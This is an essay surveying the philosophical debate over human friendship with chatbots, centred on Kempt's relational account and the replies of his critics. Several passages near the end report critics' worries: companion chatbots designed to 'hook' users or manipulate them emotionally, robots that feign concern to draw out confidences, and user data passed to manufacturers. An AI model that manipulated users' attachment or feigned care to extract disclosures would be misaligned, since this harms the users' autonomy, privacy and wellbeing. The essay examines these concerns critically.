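| Question | Can people have meaningful social relationships with chatbots? | Can people be friends with machines in a philosophically meaningful way? |
| Concept under revision | Social categories in general | The ancient concept of friendship |
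| Precedent | Pets and online relationships | New friendships between people across the globe |
| Proposed place for machines | A social category of their own | Synthetic friends, in a unique kind of relationship |
| What is at stake for people | Effects on relationships between humans | A possible contribution to a good life |

The argument becomes harder when it moves to friendship, because a society can confer social standing but not friendship. A company can appoint someone a colleague but not a friend. Two people whom everyone calls friends may secretly despise each other, and two prisoners who hide their friendship from everyone else are still friends. Whether people are friends seems to depend mainly on their attitudes to each other, and this is where the case for a chatbot as a friend is weakest.

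The same difference limits what public recognition could do. According to PhilPeople, Kempt encourages readers of the chatbot book's revised edition to argue for the relational approach in public, and compares the recognition of human-machine relationships to the animal rights movement. Such a campaign can change laws and manners, so it could stop people from mocking Ruth or oblige a company to warn her before it shuts Leo down. But it could not make Leo her friend if the relationship lacked what friendship requires.

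## Reception, criticism and Kempt's later position, 2023 to 2026

Danaher endorsed Kempt's *Synthetic Friends* on its back cover, praising its "rich and philosophically nuanced analysis". This is not an independent review, since publishers print endorsements to sell books and Danaher had already defended robot friendship. Anthony Duben reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* in April 2023 and called reading it "time well spent", whether or not the reader is inclined to accept the idea of synthetic friends.

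Most of the critics writing in 2025 responded to philosophers other than Kempt. Lott and Hasselberger argue against Darling, Jecker and Ryland, and Coggins argues against Danaher and Coeckelbergh. Neither paper cites Kempt. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* (Klingsheim, 2025), a reply to Danaher, does not cite him either. Prvulovich does cite Kempt, but criticises a chapter Kempt published in 2025 rather than his 2022 book. The other critics' objections are still relevant to Kempt's position, though some apply to it less directly than to Danaher's, because Kempt wants to recognise a separate kind of friendship.

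### Kempt after ChatGPT

Kempt revised his chatbot book in response to the release of ChatGPT. The second edition, published in 2025, adds two chapters on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In his new abstracts on PhilPeople, he writes that language models could become "the most relationally relevant technology", because they may change how people communicate, work and deal with customer service. He also concludes that language models remain a promising way to build AI.

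One of the new chapters treats language models as "relational technology". Kempt expects them to be easier to relate to socially than any earlier technology. Philosophers who debated robot rights had assumed machines like this, and real products are beginning to match that assumption.

Kempt examines these relationships through the concept of positionality, which in the social sciences usually means how a person's place in society shapes what they notice and say. If another widow tells Ruth, the imagined user of the chatbot Leo, that evenings are the worst part, she is speaking from experience. A language model can produce the same sentence, or one that suits a newlywed, without being in either position. A relational account of friendship has to explain what it means to relate to such a speaker.

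Many more people now use such programs. Replika had an estimated seven million users in 2020. Lott and Hasselberger cite newer estimates of 25 million for Replika and 150 million for Snapchat's My AI, and add that many people turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. That use complicates the separate category Kempt proposed in 2020. If one program drafts Ruth's letter to the council in the morning and comforts her at night, she can't work out what to expect from it just by knowing that it is a chatbot.

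In *Towards a Conversational Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024), Kempt, Alon Lavie and Saskia Nagel argue that making chatbots safe is too narrow an aim, and propose appropriateness as a positive standard. What is appropriate depends partly on the relationship. For example, a question about someone's divorce may be appropriate from a friend but not from a bank clerk. The same program could therefore have different duties in different roles, just as a person who is both a colleague and a friend does.

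Kempt returned to friendship in "Human–AI Friendship: An Optimistic Account", a 2025 chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *AI in Society*. Munn and Weijers restate their view in the same collection. According to Prvulovich, Kempt makes an argument similar to Danaher's, focusing on behaviour for pragmatic reasons. He also holds that philosophical debate over the concept of friendship is largely irrelevant to people who already regard an AI as their friend.

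In 2022 Kempt asked philosophers to re-examine the concept of friendship, and by 2025 he thought many users could do without their answer. His emphasis changed, but the two positions are compatible, since a philosopher can want a better concept while accepting that few users are looking for one.

### Can a user be wrong about a friendship?

Prvulovich's essay won the Bernard Williams Essay Competition in 2025, and Klingsheim's was the runner-up. Prvulovich argues against Kempt that one party's experience cannot settle whether a relationship is mutual or authentic, because that party may be mistaken. Othello trusts Iago as an honest friend while Iago is plotting to destroy him. If Othello's experience were enough, the two would be friends. Prvulovich thinks Kempt's reasoning would let people ignore mutuality and authenticity altogether.

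Kempt could reply that he called the debate irrelevant to users, and did not say that their opinion makes them right. This reply is a reconstruction, as are the others below that Kempt or Danaher "could" make. Similarly, a couple who have lived together for thirty years may not care whether a court considers them married, but the court could still find that they are not. On this reading, Kempt has given no reason to think that the users' relationships are friendships.

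Kempt could also say that chatbot users are not in Othello's position. Othello would break with Iago at once if he learned of the plot, whereas many users know they are talking to a program and carry on. A relationship that survives full knowledge isn't false in the way Othello's is. However, Prvulovich notes that an attachment can be authentic without being mutual, as when someone is openly attached to a person who does not return the feeling. So for users who understand what a chatbot is, Kempt can answer the charge of inauthenticity, but not the charge that the relationship is one-sided.

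Prvulovich argues, against Danaher, that people have evidence about a friend's mind besides behaviour. They know from their own case that humans have feelings, so they can reasonably assume that other humans do too. They also know roughly how a language model works. It learns statistical patterns in text and uses them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Prvulovich thinks these processes are the wrong kind to produce feelings. Similarly, someone watching a play has reason to doubt an actor's grief, however convincing the performance, because they know it is a play.

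Danaher could accuse Prvulovich of holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, but Klingsheim has a good answer. Among humans, friendly behaviour normally comes from friendly attitudes, and people who lack those attitudes usually reveal it eventually. Ten years of kindness from a neighbour is therefore good evidence of friendship. Klingsheim thinks that current AI systems behave in a friendly way without having any such attitudes. If so, ten years of kindness from a chatbot would not be good evidence of friendship, even by the standard we apply to humans.

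Danaher could also say that brains sound like the wrong materials when described as cells exchanging chemicals. This shows that intuitions about mechanisms are a weak guide, and Prvulovich claims only that feeling in a language model is highly unlikely. But everyone knows from their own case that a brain can produce affection, and nobody has comparable evidence about a language model.

Kempt could answer differently, drawing on his book *(Un)explainable Technology* (2024). According to his abstracts on PhilPeople, he argues that how detailed an explanation should be depends on what someone needs it for. An explanation of next-token prediction is useful to an engineer, while Ruth wants to know whether Leo will remember her sister's operation and still be running in March. That is a fair point about most of what she needs to know. But if she also wonders whether Leo minds when she is unhappy,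 the engineer's explanation is some of the best evidence she has.

Prvulovich also criticises Jecker for treating AI systems as persons because of how they behave towards others. Someone who accidentally drops a wallet is not being generous, and a bed is not caring because it supports the person lying on it. Words like "generous" and "caring" describe both an action and the attitude behind it, so calling a chatbot caring because of its behaviour assumes the point in dispute. Kempt's general account of social relationships avoids this problem, because a relationship can be embedded and consequential without anyone in it being caring. But the problem returns when he uses the word "friend", which, unlike "colleague", implies an attitude.

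Prvulovich also suggests that people value a friend's good intentions partly because the friend has singled them out. Munn and Weijers think that positive intentions and rewarding interactions are enough for friendship, but a nurse can mean well by a patient, and be pleasant company, without being the patient's friend. Leo's warmth is available to anyone who opens an account. Kempt could point out that months of conversation have tailored Leo's replies to Ruth, but that doesn't mean that Leo prefers her to anyone else.

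### Caring about a chatbot for its own sake

Lott and Hasselberger object that nobody can sensibly care about a chatbot for its own sake, because it has no good of its own. If they are right, Kempt cannot defend machine friendship just by dropping the requirement that the machine care about the person. He cannot rely on the comparison with pets either, since Lott and Hasselberger accept that a person and an animal can be real friends, partly because an animal's life can go well or badly for the animal itself.

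Lott and Hasselberger think a chatbot's character is a tool, like its software, because its makers designed it to serve human needs. This is their response to a defender of chatbots who might say that users love the character and not the software. They give the example of Lamentbot, an imaginary program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. A virus that made the character cheerful would break the program, so a therapist who wanted what was good for Lamentbot would have to choose between working software with a miserable character and broken software with a happy one.

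The example shows that what is good for the program can be bad for the character, but it does not show that being made for a purpose prevents the character from having a good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger themselves allow that gentle dogs bred for companionship need not be mere tools.

They give a better reason in a note, where they say that a fictional character's good is itself fictional. A reader can hope that Hermione Granger passes her exams, but no one benefits if she does. Leo is more responsive than Hermione, since Ruth can tell it good news and get a delighted answer. But her news changes only what the character says, unless something behind the character can be better or worse off.

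Lott and Hasselberger go further and claim that caring about a chatbot for its own sake hardly makes sense. They compare it to being terrified of a water bottle while insisting that nothing about it is dangerous. Fear involves seeing something as a threat, and the care between friends involves seeing the other as having a good that matters. Their claim seems too strong. Many people are afraid of spiders they know to be harmless, and their fear is real even though it is unreasonable. Someone could likewise stay attached to a chatbot while knowing that nothing can be good for it. But this does not help Kempt much, because he wants to show that such relationships can be part of a good life, and an attachment that resembles a phobia is unlikely to be.

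Kempt could make more use of Lott and Hasselberger's qualification. They reject friendship with AI only in "the most central and familiar sense", and leave open that people might reasonably relate to AI in other ways, for instance as an art object or a fictional character. A synthetic friendship could be one of those other ways. Ruth would then care whether her conversations with Leo go well, without imagining that they go well for Leo.

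Jecker similarly describes an e-friendship as a valuable whole, with the person and the robot as its parts. Lott and Hasselberger reply that a friendship is a whole made up of each friend's care for the other. Kempt could accept this for human friendships and say that synthetic ones work differently. But if neither party cares about the other for the other's own sake, it is hard to see what the relationship has in common with friendship.

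### Honesty and privacy between friends

Coggins requires friends to disclose honestly something they do not tell everyone. This could be an unpopular hobby or a wish to leave one's job, and need not be a dangerous secret. A robot can produce a moving story about its past, but Coggins would count the story as fiction.

Honest disclosure is too strict a condition for all friendship. Four-year-olds make friends in a sandpit without confiding anything, and if Lott and Hasselberger are right that animals can be friends, some friends cannot speak. But Coggins has described the way many adult friendships begin and deepen. This still matters for Kempt because people use companion chatbots largely for confiding.

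Kempt could also say that a chatbot can disclose some true things about itself. It could tell Ruth that it is a program, that it has lost the record of last week's conversation, or that its maker may change it. Such honesty would fit his rejection of anthropomorphism, but it involves no risk. In Coggins's example, a gay man who comes out to one trusted colleague gives that person information that could be used to hurt him. Leo has nothing to lose by admitting that it is a program, and would tell any other user the same.

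Coggins raises two further worries about privacy. Someone who believes that a robot is their friend will probably confide in it, but many robots send what they hear to their manufacturers, under contracts that people seldom read. A robot that shared nothing would avoid this problem, but Coggins thinks it would still wrong its user, because it would get the user to confide in it by seeming to care, like a person who pretends to be concerned in order to hear about someone's troubles.

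Kempt's separate category for machines helps with the worry about feigned concern, because a user who knows what Leo is need not believe that it cares. But the category does not protect the user's data. Ruth can understand what Leo is while the details of her hospital appointments go to a company's servers. She would soon stop confiding in a human friend who reported everything she said to an employer. Confidentiality is therefore a reasonable requirement for a synthetic friend, and engineers already know how to work towards it, unlike mutual care.

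### Companion chatbots and wellbeing

Kempt's claim that machine friendships may contribute to a good life depends partly on how they affect people. Munn and Weijers give some evidence that they can be good, for example by providing users with the experience of emotional support. Muldoon and Parke (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Cruel companionship* that companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design.

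Muldoon and Parke take their title from Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, in which the thing a person is attached to hinders the flourishing they hope for. On this account, Ruth could truthfully say that Leo comforts her every evening while the habit slowly made her more isolated. This theory describes how companion chatbots could harm people but does not establish how often they do.

Klingsheim gives a commercial reason to expect harm. Companies earn more when people use their products more, so they have an incentive to build chatbots that "hook" users at the expense of other activities and relationships. A person who tried to monopolise someone's attention would be a bad friend, or arguably no friend at all. This objection is hard for Danaher or Kempt to dismiss, because it concerns how the chatbot behaves, not whether it has feelings. But it is an objection to a business model,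 and a public library that lent out companion chatbots would have little reason to prolong Ruth's conversations.

Lott and Hasselberger point to a loss that a survey of users' moods could miss. Close friendships demand patience, forgiveness and sacrifice, and people can develop these virtues by meeting those demands. A companion with no needs makes no such demands, which some users consider an advantage. How much the loss matters probably depends on the rest of a person's life. A woman who spends all day nursing her husband has enough demands on her patience, and an undemanding companion in the evening may be what she needs. A teenager with no close friends may find the same companion so easy to be with that he never learns to get along with anyone else.

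Users' accounts cannot show which outcome is more common. When Replika's maker, Luka, disabled erotic roleplay in early 2023, one user wrote that it was "like losing a best friend". The remark is evidence of a strong attachment, but it does not show whether the attachment made the user better off. Someone who says a chatbot eased her loneliness cannot know how she would have felt with a dog or a weekly phone call instead.

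A randomised trial can make that comparison by giving some lonely people a chatbot and others a different kind of company. It should measure both how lonely they feel and how much time they spend with other people. If the chatbot users felt less lonely but had stopped seeing their friends, the trial would support the claim that chatbots relieve loneliness and count against the claim that they contribute to a good life.
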